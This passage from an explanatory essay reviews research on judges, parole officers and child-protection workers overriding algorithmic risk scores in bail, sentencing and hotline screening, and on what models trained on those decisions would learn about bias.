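Some gap would have appeared even without overrides, because Black defendants had higher scores on average. If judges had always followed the default and set money bail for everyone with a high score, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points more likely to have money bail set. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

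Most of the racial difference in the recommendation's effect comes from differences between judges, who mostly work in different counties, rather than from individual judges treating Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same score. When Albright accounts for each judge's general response to the law, the racial difference shrinks by 75% and is no longer statistically significant.

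A made-up example shows how this can happen. One county has 950 white and 50 Black defendants, and its judge overrides the default for half of each group. Another has 600 white and 400 Black defendants, and its judge overrides the default for 80% of each group. Neither judge treats the two groups differently, but together they override the default for 62% of white defendants and 77% of Black defendants.

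This doesn't rule out prejudice among Kentucky's judges. The average response to the recommendation was 15 percentage points, but judges responded about 4 points less for every 10 additional percentage points of Black defendants among their cases. Perhaps these judges face tougher elections or have had more bad experiences with people they released. Albright suggests that the recommendation may give them less political protection in racially mixed places. Prejudice could also affect how severe a court is with everyone, and Albright cites research finding that racially mixed jurisdictions in the American South are more punitive in similar cases. An auditor who checked each judge for unequal treatment would miss this pattern, but a model trained on the whole state's decisions would learn it if its inputs included race, county or anything closely related to them.

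### Virginia's lenience towards young offenders

Virginia uses its score in sentencing. In 2002 the state adopted a tool to identify the least risky 25% of people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences whom the sentencing guidelines would send to prison or jail. The tool recommends diverting these people to probation, a community sanction or, for those facing prison, a shorter jail term. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges diverted 34% of eligible offenders before the tool was adopted and 33% afterwards. The median judge diverted about 40% of the people the tool recommended, the strictest about 20% and the most lenient almost 70%. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan also describe judges' use of the score as highly variable.

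The judges paid attention to the score. In a talk on the research, Doleac (2019) reported that scoring just above the low-risk cutoff raised an offender's chance of incarceration by 6 to 7 percentage points. People just above and just below the cutoff have almost the same risk, so the difference must come mainly from the label. But Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found no detectable improvement in public safety and no fall in incarceration. They attribute this to judges' systematic departures from the recommendations, which they call "suggestive of alternative objectives".

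Age is the clearest case. In the working paper that preceded the article, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) report that judges were systematically lenient towards young offenders despite their high risk of reoffending. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a milder sentence because they consider young people less blameworthy. Unlike the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, a sentencing judge may take blame into account, so she can agree that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still have a good reason to keep him out of prison.

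Suppose a 19-year-old and a 40-year-old commit the same theft, their risks of reoffending are 45% and 25%, and the judge gives both probation. A system that learns risk from her decisions will underestimate how often teenagers reoffend. One that only imitates her sentences will learn a defensible policy but not the reason for it. If its inputs omit age, it may recommend the same leniency for anyone with a short criminal record, since young people tend to have short records.

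Some departures in Virginia are harder to defend. Albright notes that the Virginia research also found signs of more lenient treatment for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same score. A young white offender's diversion may reflect his youth, his race or both, and it isn't possible to tell which from his case record.

### A randomised trial in Dane County

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) report what they believe is the first randomised trial of how a modern risk score affects judges' decisions. The score, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and eight facts about criminal history to rate the risks of missing court and of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6. It also flags people at risk of committing a violent crime. The researchers group its recommendations into a signature bond (a promise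 to return, with no payment), a cash bond below $1,000, or a larger one.

Court staff calculated the score in every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. The trial enrolled people for about 30 months, starting in mid-2017. The 2020 analysis covers the first 12 months, about 1,890 people.

The judge chose a signature bond in 74% of cases with the score and 75% without it. This suggests that the judge would have made the same decision without the score in most acceptances and most overrides, although changes in opposite directions could cancel out.

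The score may have made the judge more lenient toward women and stricter toward men it rated as risky. The judge set a cash bond for 21% of women without the score and 16% with it. The researchers call the evidence suggestive at most. The formula does not include sex, so any real difference between women and men probably comes partly from how the judge used the score. The score had little effect on the existing bias against non-white men.

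Imai and colleagues also estimate that the recommendations may be too severe unless a new crime is considered much worse than jailing someone unnecessarily. The score had a small overall effect on the judge, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly conclude from their review that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

In some places, a person changes the recommendation before the judge sees it. Riley (2024), who interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work across eight jurisdictions, notes that pretrial officers can override risk assessments too. If an officer changes "release" to "detain" and the judge detains, the decision counts as an override if the court stores the original recommendation, but as an acceptance if it stores the officer's.

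### Closer supervision and fewer arrests

Parole and probation officers override recommendations about how closely to supervise someone, and two studies of these overrides reach opposite conclusions. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) covers 8,352 people on parole in Georgia whose scores were next to a cutoff between supervision levels. Officers chose closer supervision than the algorithm recommended (a harsh override) for 15% of them and looser supervision (a lenient override) for 11%. Within three years, police had arrested 55% of the people with harsh overrides, compared with 62% of those whose officers followed the algorithm. The gap was 5 to 8 percentage points after adjusting for recorded differences between the groups. Lenient overrides made no detectable difference. Assamidanov and Powell conclude that harsh overrides reduced reoffending.

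Assamidanov and Powell's evidence is too weak for that conclusion. They say officers were assigned to parolees at random, but their main calculation just compares people whose officers overrode the algorithm with people whose officers did not. The people with harsh overrides were slightly older and had fewer past drug arrests, though more past arrests for violence, so they might have had fewer new arrests anyway. Assamidanov and Powell reply that officers choose people they consider riskier for harsh overrides, which should make the benefit look smaller than it is. This assumes officers can tell who is riskier, which the data don't establish.

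*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) studied 259,571 people under federal supervision. Officers overrode the risk level for 10.6% of them, almost always upwards. Within two years, 15% of the people with overrides were arrested again, compared with 19% of everyone in the study. Cohen and colleagues found that the adjusted risk levels predicted arrests less well than the original ones. In both this study and the Georgia one, people with harsh overrides had fewer arrests. The Georgia researchers credit the officers with preventing crime, while Cohen and colleagues conclude that the officers predicted it poorly. Neither study can fully separate prevention from prediction, and the same problem applies to the treatment orders of the skilled judges in the mid-Atlantic city.

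The federal data do show one clear reason for overrides, which is a conviction for a sexual offence. People with such convictions were 3% of those under supervision but 26% of those with overrides. Federal policy allows officers to override the score for this group, and policy overrides make up nearly half the total. The score predicts any new arrest, whereas officers and policymakers may care more about a rare but terrible crime, or about being blamed for one. Partly as a result, harsh overrides fall disproportionately on white people, who are 35% of those under supervision but 54% of those with overrides. For Black people the figures are 35% and 25%.

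### When a model copies prejudice and when it reverses it

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) shows that an algorithm trained on prejudiced decisions can either reproduce the prejudice or reverse it, depending on what the model learns to predict.

Suppose two groups of 100 defendants have the same scores, and the algorithm recommends releasing everyone. In each group, 60 people look safe to the judge, 20 look doubtful and 20 look dangerous. If all were released, 3 of those who look safe, 5 of those who look doubtful and 10 of those who look dangerous would commit misconduct, so the true rate is 18% in both groups. In group A, the judge detains only the 20 who look dangerous. She is prejudiced against group B, so there she also detains the 20 who look doubtful. Her harsh overrides are therefore twice as common in group B.

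| What the model learns to predict | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's decision to detain | 20% | 40% |
| Misconduct among people she released | 8 of 80 (10%) | 3 of 60 (5%) |
| Misconduct, counting everyone she detained as a case of it | 28% | 43% |
| True rate of misconduct if everyone were released | 18% | 18% |

A model trained on the judge's decisions reproduces her prejudice. A model trained on outcomes among released people rates group B as safer, because the judge released only its safest members. The third model also reproduces her prejudice, because it treats every harsh override as correct, as naive learning does.

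Rambachan and Roth prove a more general version using police searches. An officer searches a person if the estimated chance of finding something illegal is at least c, but he lowers this threshold to c − b for a group he dislikes, where b measures his prejudice. As b grows, he searches more people from that group who are unlikely to be carrying anything, so the share of successful searches falls or stays the same. A model trained on the results of these searches predicts a lower risk for that group, while a model trained on his decisions to search predicts that he will search more of them. Searches add data on the disfavoured group, whereas detention removes it, but Rambachan and Roth show that the reversal also occurs when prejudice removes data, as when a biased manager hires fewer people from one group.

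They tested this with records of police stops in New York from 2008 to 2013, including more than 350,000 searches. They deleted some of the searches to create datasets with different amounts of prejudice, and hid the officers' stated reasons for the stops from the models. As the prejudice increased, the model trained on what the searches found put fewer Black people in the riskier half, while the model trained on decisions to search put more.

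The reversal depends on the decision-maker having useful private information. If the judge in the example had chosen whom to detain at random within each group, the misconduct rate among released people would be 18% in both, and the second model would treat the groups equally. Most bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city predicted misconduct poorly, so real data might show little reversal. Rambachan and Roth also assume that prejudice does not distort the measured outcome. If police are quicker to arrest members of group B for the same behaviour, training on arrests can reintroduce the prejudice.

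The reversed bias is also unfair. The second model underestimates risk in both groups, and more so for group B, because its training data excludes the people the judge detained. Removing race from the inputs doesn't reliably solve the problem. If the other inputs fully reveal a person's race, the reversal remains. If they reveal it only partly, the gap between groups can move in either direction.

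### Whether a human with the final say protects anyone

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws and policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion, and 7 demand that human involvement be "meaningful". Green argues that they all rely on people to oversee algorithms, which people generally do badly. Police officers in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often reject algorithmic advice, but mostly in ways that jail more people, and often with worse results for Black defendants.

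Green also argues that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt bad algorithms. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court accepted the use of a commercial risk score in sentencing on the understanding that judges would use their discretion. If the score is faulty and the judge fails to notice, the company that sells it and the agency that chose it can blame the judge. According to Albright, recommendations in Kentucky shifted blame away from judges and towards the legislature. Both can happen in the same court, since a judge who follows the recommendation can blame the legislature, which can reply that she was free to ignore it.

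Green wants agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable and to provide evidence that any planned human oversight works, rather than rely on the person at the end of the process. The public could review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Green does not argue for letting algorithms decide alone, and notes that child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

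Defenders of discretion can reply that many overrides Green would count as failures serve aims the score leaves out. Green makes much of this case too, noting that public policies have vague and conflicting goals and that a fixed rule can't respond to circumstances its designers never considered. Virginia judges' leniency towards young people is a good example, because a judge who followed the score strictly would punish them for their youth, which makes them less blameworthy.

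But this reply is a much weaker defence of how Kentucky and Virginia judges used their discretion. Nobody has proposed a legitimate aim that would require the default to protect white defendants about twice as much as Black ones. Even a good aim is served badly when the outcome depends on which judge hears the case, and a Virginia offender recommended for diversion had anywhere from a 20% to an almost 70% chance of getting it. If the state wants mercy for young offenders, legislators could build it into the recommendation, so that a teenager would no longer need a sympathetic judge to override the score.

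## The Allegheny child-abuse hotline: overrides that corrected faulty scores

Green's example of people catching an algorithm's errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A computing fault showed workers at the county's child-abuse hotline the wrong risk scores for many families, and the workers often made the decision that the correct score would have supported. Researchers later recalculated the scores, so they could check the workers' decisions against a known error, which nobody could do in the bail courts.

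### How the hotline and its tool work

When someone reports that a child may be in danger, a hotline worker decides whether to send an investigator or close the case. State law requires an investigation whenever the report alleges abuse in the legal sense, so workers have a choice mainly in cases of suspected neglect. These make up about 85% of the reports studied in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). The worker can look the family up in the county's databases, which hold hundreds of facts about earlier reports, criminal records, behavioural health and use of welfare.

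In August 2016, the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses those records into a score from 1 to 20. The original version used two statistical models, one to estimate each child's chance of being removed from home and the other to estimate the chance of being reported again. The tool converted both estimates to the 20-point scale and showed the worker only the highest score in the case. If one child scored 15 for a new report and a sibling scored 17 for removal, the worker saw 17.

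When any child scored 18 or more for removal, the original tool labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, though the worker could still close it with a supervisor's approval. This label was the tool's only recommendation, and in every other case the worker saw only a number. Closing a labelled case was therefore a lenient override. Investigating a family with a score of 5 went against the score but was not strictly an override, because the tool had made no recommendation. Most of the corrections described below were of this kind.

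The tool was still in use in late 2026, according to Allegheny County's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The county has updated it several times. It now predicts only whether a court will remove the child within two years, and it does not use race as an input. If a case scores above 17 and involves a child aged 16 or under, the worker sees a high-risk notice instead of a number, and a supervisor must still approve closing it. Since October 2019, the tool has also recommended closing cases that score 12 or less and involve no child aged six or under. The county describes the score as the likelihood of a child experiencing harm, but removal is only a proxy for harm, because courts sometimes remove children who would have been safe at home, and some children who come to harm are never removed.

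### What workers did with the wrong scores

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) explain in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that some of the tool's database queries during calls wrongly returned zero. The tool could therefore treat a family with several earlier reports as having none. Workers didn't know about the fault, which lasted until February 2019.

The researchers recalculated each score from the correct records and compared this corrected score with the one the worker had seen. Their data ran to December 2017 and covered 11,802 referrals (reports to the hotline), excluding cases where the worker had no choice. If workers had followed the tool, families with the same displayed score would have been equally likely to be investigated, whatever their corrected scores were.

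| Cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All cases that showed the mandatory label | 66% |
| Cases that showed the label only because of an error | 57% |
| Shown score of 11 to 15, corrected score higher | almost 60% |
| Shown score of 11 to 15, corrected score the same or lower | about 30% |

Workers also investigated about 30% of the families with the lowest displayed scores, but only a very small share of those with the lowest corrected scores. Among families who should have had the mandatory label, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

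The most obvious explanation is that workers could still see the correct records. In the notation used for bail judges, the tool calculated a(X′), where X′ was the family's record with some entries replaced by zeros, while the worker could read X. Workers also heard the caller's account and had time to look things up. A report takes 25 to 35 minutes on average from the start of the call to the finished write-up, far longer than a bail hearing in the mid-Atlantic city.

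Another reason, De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest, is that the workers had learned to read the records before the tool existed. The researchers wondered whether people hired later would do as well.

### Whether experience mattered

Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, answered that question using 28,736 referrals that 76 workers handled between December 2016 and December 2019. Eleven were senior workers who had done the job before the tool was introduced, 16 were junior workers who had started afterwards, and 49 were temporary. To study the fault, Cheng and Chouldechova used the 14,475 referrals for which they had both the score workers saw and the corrected score.

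Newer workers corrected the errors just as well. In cases without the mandatory label, a score that was too low raised the chance of an investigation by 14 percentage points among senior workers, 15 among junior workers and 14 among temporary workers, compared with correctly scored cases that had the same shown score and similar details. Workers seem to have needed access to the records but not experience working without the tool. However, junior workers shared an office with people who had that experience and may have picked up their habits. An agency where everyone learned the job with the tool might get different results.

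Experience did affect how often workers investigated. At an average score of 13, junior workers were about 6 percentage points less likely than senior ones to investigate a similar case. Their decisions also followed the score slightly more closely. Each extra point raised the chance of an investigation by 1.1 percentage points among junior workers and 0.8 among senior ones. Cheng and Chouldechova had no good measure of whether a child was in danger, so they don't say which group decided better. Supervisors said they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced workers, which could explain part of the difference.

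Workers of all kinds were much better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. A score that was too low raised the chance of an investigation by 12 percentage points overall, while one that was too high lowered it by only 4. Perhaps workers notice an alarming record missing from the score more easily than they notice that nothing in the file justifies a high score. They may also worry more about missing a child in danger than about making an unnecessary visit.

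### How much the corrections prove

In 2022, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova re-examined the episode in a second paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, with stricter methods and a slightly different sample. Their counts show that the fault rarely produced a false mandatory label. Of 10,946 referrals, 41 had the label when they shouldn't have, while 1,958 should have had it and didn't.

The difference between 57% and 66% is weak evidence, because with 41 cases the 57% rate has a margin of error of about 15 points in either direction. It is also unclear whether 57% is a good result. The workers overrode false labels somewhat more often than true ones, but they probably investigated more of the mislabelled families than they would have without the label. Fogliato and colleagues find hints of this. The mislabelled families were more likely to be investigated than similar families without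 a label, and the investigations were less likely to lead to any help. They call this a slight tendency towards automation bias. It may also be convenience, because a worker who doubted the label had to persuade a supervisor before closing the case.

Most overrides of the label had nothing to do with the fault. Workers and supervisors closed about a third of all labelled cases, and the label was correct by the tool's own standard in 891 of the 932 cases that showed it. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that workers have other things to consider, such as what the caller said, whether the county has just investigated the family, and how many investigators are free. The study doesn't show whether these overrides were right.

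The evidence on scores that were too low is much stronger because there were thousands of them. But workers could produce the pattern without noticing any errors. Suppose two families are both listed with a score of 12. The score is correct for one family, but the other's should be 18 because the calculation left out three earlier reports. A worker who reads only the files and never looks at the score will be more likely to investigate the second family, so she avoids the error without detecting it.

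Workers don't seem to have ignored the tool completely. Among families whose corrected score required the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards, although the overall share stayed at about 45%. This rise is puzzling because the fault hid the label in more than two-thirds of these cases. Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations. The scores workers saw were still fairly high for most of these families, and the tool's arrival may have led workers to pay more attention to family history in general. If the second explanation is right, the tool changed how workers read the files even when its score was wrong.

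Another result suggests that workers did more than correct the faulty scores. Among families with the same *corrected* score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the shown score had been too low as when it had been right. If workers had only corrected for the fault, the odds would have been the same. The fault did not affect families at random, so the affected families may have been in more danger than even their corrected scores indicated. Some scores may also have risen because of the investigations, since the researchers recalculated them later and records change as a case develops, for example when the county identifies a different adult as the suspected abuser. The researchers consider these changes much less important than the false zeros.

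The corrected score is the original algorithm's estimate with the right inputs, not the truth about a child. It predicts removals and new reports, which are also human decisions. When workers' decisions match the corrected score, they have probably used the same records in roughly the same way as the algorithm. Such a match doesn't show that they knew anything the algorithm was not designed to use.

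De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore looked at what happened after the investigations. An investigator visits the family and decides whether to "accept" it for service, which means opening a case and offering help or supervision. Among families with shown scores of 11 to 15, investigators accepted more than half of those whose score had been too low but only 15% of the others. This is better evidence that the hotline workers chose well, because investigators don't see the score and work in different offices. But acceptance is also a human decision, and investigators can read about the same earlier reports that made the hotline worker uneasy. The evidence also has a selective labels problem, since investigators never visit the families whose cases hotline workers close.

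### Race and the hotline

The fault also distorted the evidence on race. Cheng and Chouldechova found that among cases with the same shown score, workers were 3.5 percentage points more likely to investigate if the referral involved a Black child. After the researchers accounted for the fault, the gap shrank to 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Scores were more often too high for white families and too low for Black families, so an auditor who relied on the shown scores might have concluded that the workers were prejudiced.

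A gap of 5.5 points remained after the county repaired the fault, but it almost disappeared when the researchers compared cases with similar allegations and other details. This makes direct discrimination by hotline workers less likely, but the allegations themselves could reflect prejudice. If teachers or doctors describe the same situation in more alarming terms when the family is Black, adjusting for the allegation hides that bias.

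Fogliato and colleagues compare the workers with a hypothetical system that selects families for investigation using only the scores shown to the workers. It selects the highest-scoring families until it matches the workers' total number of investigations.

| Who decides | Referrals with a Black child investigated | Other referrals investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
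| Workers with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| The tool alone | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

By these figures, the tool didn't change the racial gap, and the workers kept the gap smaller than it would have been if the tool had decided alone. Workers responded to the score in much the same way for Black families as for others, so the smaller gap came from the other information they considered. With correct scores, the tool's own gap might have been even larger, because the fault more often lowered the scores of Black families.

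Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, made a similar comparison and also found that workers reduced the tool's disparities. An article with the same title by GroupLens (2022), a University of Minnesota research lab, describes one way this happened. A worker checked the parents' criminal records only for signs of drug abuse, and dismissed a prison term from ten years earlier because it "has nothing to do with what's going on today". The article adds that workers may not have reduced the disparities on purpose. In transcripts analysed by Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, caseworkers elsewhere similarly justified disagreeing with a score by saying that it relied too much on history.

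Rittenhouse and colleagues object that comparing the workers with the tool alone is purely theoretical, since nobody designed the tool to run without people. They ask instead whether workers treat families more equally with the tool than they did before it. Using 79,725 referrals from 2010 to 2019, they compare the racial gap in investigations before and after the tool was introduced in August 2016. Before the tool, workers were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral if it involved a Black child. The gap narrowed by 3.3 points overall and by 6.0 points, or about two-thirds, among families with scores of 18 to 20.

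The high-risk rule probably explains much of this change. Before the tool, workers closed high-scoring cases more often when the family was white. Once closing such a case required a supervisor's approval, they investigated more high-scoring white families. The racial gap in removals from home also narrowed, by 1.7 points, although that estimate is less certain.

These results conflict with the unchanged 9-point gap that Fogliato and colleagues report. Part of the reason may be that their study covers only three years, and its estimates are too imprecise to rule out a change of 3 points. Rittenhouse and colleagues' own results also depend on the period studied. An earlier draft, *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protective Services* (2022), used data from 2015 onwards and found a large effect on the gap among the highest-scoring families but no significant effect on the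 overall gap. In the 2026 version, the overall gap drops sharply in the year the tool was introduced and then partly returns, while the improvement among high-scoring families lasts. The effect on high-scoring families is therefore the more dependable finding. Two of the three authors built the tool for the county, which they disclose.

Any comparison of the years before and after the tool was introduced can also reflect other changes from the same period. Randomised trials of similar tools in Colorado and Pennsylvania avoid this weakness.

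Workers and the algorithm can both reduce disparities, despite the apparent dispute over which one does. Workers moderated the algorithm's heavy reliance on a family's history, and the high-risk rule stopped them from closing so many cases involving white families with high scores. Giving either the workers or the algorithm full control could widen the gap.

A smaller gap is an improvement only if it doesn't leave children in danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted missed cases, meaning referrals that workers closed but where a child entered foster care within six months. These fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of referrals for white families and from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black families. This suggests the tool helped both groups, although foster care is an imperfect sign of danger, especially if courts remove Black children more readily.

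### What a system would learn from these overrides

Suppose the county had trained a new model on the workers' decisions while the fault was still there, using the same inputs as the tool. In a made-up example, the inputs show no earlier reports for 100 families. This is correct for 60 of them, and workers investigate 18 of those (30%). The other 40 have earlier reports that the query missed, and workers investigate 24 of those (60%). The model can't tell the two groups apart, so it learns that workers investigate 42% of families with no earlier reports.

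The 42% estimate is too high for the 60 families who have no history and too low for the 40 who do. It becomes less accurate when the county repairs the query. A zero then means that nobody has reported the family before, but the model still predicts a 42% chance of an investigation because it learned to compensate for the fault. It therefore overstates the risk for families with clean records.

Training on the correct records would avoid this problem but achieve very little. The workers' decisions followed the corrected score fairly closely, so the new model would probably resemble the county's existing tool with its inputs repaired. It would also learn the workers' other habits, such as the senior workers' greater readiness to investigate. If training treated a mandatory label as wrong whenever a worker closed the case, the model would mostly learn from cases where the label was calculated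 correctly and the worker had another reason to close the case, such as a recent investigation, that the tool's inputs may not show.

Repairing the query fixes the problem for every family without training a model on the workers' decisions. Those decisions could have been more useful as a warning. While the fault lasted, the county could see that workers were investigating about 30% of the families with the lowest displayed scores. That rate alone didn't prove anything was wrong, but comparing a sample of those families' files with the inputs the tool had used would have revealed the false zeros.

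The tool could also have shown workers its inputs, so that someone with a thick file could see that it had counted no earlier reports. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this might have exposed the fault, but they warn that workers might also have trusted the summary and stopped opening the files, which had allowed them to avoid the errors.

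## Child-protection trials in Colorado and Pennsylvania: workers with a different aim

In a randomised trial in one Colorado county, Grimon and Mills (2026, *Better Together?*) found that child-protection teams who could see a properly working risk score investigated low-scoring children about as often as high-scoring ones. Children still came to less harm when the team had the score than when it didn't. This is stronger evidence than the before-and-after comparisons from Allegheny County. One explanation they offer is that the score measured how much danger a child was in, while the teams also considered how much an investigation would help.

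### The Colorado trial

The county, which the researchers don't name, is one of the largest in the state. Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five workers review new reports of abuse and neglect. A team reads out the allegation, looks up the family's records and discusses the case until everyone agrees on whether to send an investigator. About 30% of reports lead to an investigation.

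The tool comes from the developers of the Allegheny County tool and, like that tool, scores children from 1 to 20 for the chance of entering foster care within two years. That chance was 14% at a score of 15 and 48% at a score of 20. The tool relies mainly on the family's past contact with the agency and has no data on the new allegation. It doesn't recommend anything, so workers who depart from its ranking are not strictly overriding it.

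From November 2020 to March 2022, a computer randomly assigned households to have their scores shown to teams or hidden, and a household usually kept its assignment if someone reported it again. The analysis covers 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. Teams didn't have to use the tool, but they recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

### Hospital records as a measure of harm

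Foster care placements and new reports depend on other people's decisions, so Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records. These cover children whether or not a team investigated them, whereas misconduct in bail cases can be observed only if the defendant is released. The records can't show what would have happened to any one child had the team decided differently, but random assignment makes the trial's two groups comparable.

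The researchers counted six things: urgent admissions, admissions with an injury, emergency visits that ordinary care could have prevented, visits involving drugs or alcohol, injuries from assault or self-harm, and diagnoses of maltreatment. They started counting 30 days after the report, because an investigator may send a child to a doctor for an old problem. They put the six counts on a common scale and averaged them into a harm index.

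Access to the tool lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely children's results vary). For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than the rest. Injury admissions fell 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. The share of children with extremely high harm (the worst 1% of both groups combined) fell from 1.5% to 0.6%.

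These results are encouraging but not conclusive. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large in the index about 5% of the time, and in injuries about 7% of the time. The researchers registered the six measures in advance, but not how they combined them or the comparison of extreme cases. But all six measures fell, and other ways of combining them gave similar results. The score failed to appear for 11% of the children assigned to the tool, and those children did no better than the children without the tool.

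The findings have also changed between versions. An earlier abstract, in the American Economic Association's conference programme *Decision-Making in Child Protective Services* (2024), reports a 32% fall in injury hospitalisations and says that teams with the tool investigated fewer high-scoring children and more low-scoring ones. The second result disappeared when the researchers excluded 544 children whose cases had gone to overflow meetings, where nobody consulted the tool. In the current version, the tool has almost no effect on the relationship between scores and investigations, which is nearly flat with or without it.

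### The same number of investigations, but different children

The tool didn't change the total number of investigations either, so the teams must have chosen different children with similar scores. To test whether teams with the tool chose better, Grimon and Mills looked at the children whom teams left alone. Random assignment meant that the children assigned to teams with and without the tool were equally at risk at the start. If the children left alone by teams with the tool later had less harm, those teams must have been better at recognising who was safe. The harm index for these children was 0.06 standard deviations lower, though this difference could also be chance.

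A second check came from investigators, who found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the tool, compared with 6% when it didn't. The investigators didn't have access to the tool, so its scores are unlikely to have made them look harder.

To find out how the score could have helped teams that didn't follow it, the researchers analyzed the notes teams typed during their discussions. A statistical model that sorted the notes into 131 topics predicted whether a team had seen the score only slightly better than chance. The researchers then searched for words related to what the tool did and didn't cover. Teams with the tool were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate".

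Grimon and Mills suggest that a summary of the family's history gave the team more time to think about what had changed. Consistent with this, the reduction in harm was concentrated in cases where the notes contained signs of doubt, such as a question mark or the word "unclear". But the notes are weak evidence of how the team reasoned. The changes in wording are small, and a team that has just read out a score based on history may write "prior" more often without thinking differently.

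### Risk and the benefit of acting

A team that fully accepts the scores can also have good reason to investigate a child with a lower one. Suppose it has time to investigate only one of two children. Child A has a 30% risk of serious harm, but an investigator visited last month and a social worker already sees the family every week, so another investigation would reduce the risk only to 28%. Child B has a 12% risk, and nobody has offered the family any help, so an investigation would reduce the risk to 4%.

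| | Risk without an investigation | Risk with an investigation | Cases of harm prevented per 100 such children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child A | 30% | 28% | 2 |
| Child B | 12% | 4% | 8 |

A risk score ranks A first, but the benefit of an investigation is how much it lowers the risk, and that is greatest for B. A team that investigates B contradicts the ranking and prevents four times as much harm as it would by investigating A.

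A system built to treat risk as the target would classify this decision as an error, and an administrator who rated teams by their agreement with the score would mark the team down. A system that learned naively from the decision would instead wrongly score B as being in more danger than A. Anyone who used that new score for another purpose, such as choosing which children should see a paediatrician, would put the safer child first. A system that only copied the team's choices would get these two cases right. But if its inputs left out last month's visit, it would also learn to pass over children with A's history whom nobody had visited for years.

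The problem is much smaller in bail courts. Detention prevents nearly all the misconduct a defendant would have committed before trial, so detaining the riskiest defendant usually prevents the most misconduct. Investigating a family, by contrast, may change a great deal or nothing.

Some facts from the Colorado county fit the example. Of the children with the highest scores, 30% had been the subject of an investigation in the previous year, and many had open cases. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) also describes it as a normal part of the job to judge whether the agency's involvement would reduce future harm.

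Another possible explanation is that the workers had information the score lacked. The score ignores the new allegation, so a team that has just heard about a loaded gun within a child's reach may estimate the risk better. The comparison of children who weren't visited supports this explanation at least as well, because it shows that the teams were better at recognising danger, not that they were trying to judge the benefit of a visit. The law also explains some departures from the ranking. It requires an investigation of a sexual abuse allegation even if the family has no history, and it doesn't allow one on the basis of a long history if the new report doesn't describe abuse or neglect.

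The trial provides indirect evidence about benefit. The two groups started alike and had the same number of investigations, and the agency's other services barely changed. If the fall in harm is real, the investigations chosen with the tool must have prevented more harm on average. But teams could have achieved this without thinking about benefit, by looking for immediate dangers that a visit happens to be good at reducing.

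### Whether the tool would have done better alone

Grimon and Mills couldn't test the tool without human decision-makers, because the law requires some investigations and forbids others. Instead, they used the children whose scores had stayed hidden to estimate what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% with the highest scores.

When the team and the tool agreed, the hospital records showed the outcome. When the team investigated a child whom the tool would not have selected for investigation, the researchers assumed the child would have been no worse off without the investigation, which favours the tool. When the team did not investigate a child whom the tool would have selected, the researchers assumed an investigation would have lowered the child's harm index by a fixed amount, and they tried a range of amounts.

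Even with this advantage, the tool alone did slightly worse than people using the tool unless an investigation lowered the index by more than one standard deviation. That would be an implausibly large effect, about twice the gap between children who entered foster care and those who didn't. However, the difference between the tool alone and people using it was small enough to be due to chance. The exercise also assumes that every additional investigation would help by the same amount, except for children who had no hospital visits to prevent. If many high-scoring children resemble child A, the exercise probably still overstates how well the tool alone would do.

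The second exercise tests whether the county should have made investigations mandatory at the top of the scale. Among children with a score of 20 whom teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the score was hidden, but only 0.1 above when the team could see it. A mandatory rule could therefore have caught many endangered children before the county had the tool. Teams with the tool seem to have found most such children without a mandatory rule, although they investigated no more high-scoring children overall than teams without the tool.

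This exercise uses the later harm to children who were not investigated to estimate how much harm more investigations could prevent. If investigations would have done little for those children, a mandatory rule would achieve even less than estimated. The estimate is also imprecise because few children had a score of 20.

Following the tool alone would have meant investigating Hispanic and low-income children more often than the teams did. The researchers found no sign that these extra investigations would have reduced harm to either group, compared with the results of teams using the tool.

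### Northampton County, where the score did change who got help

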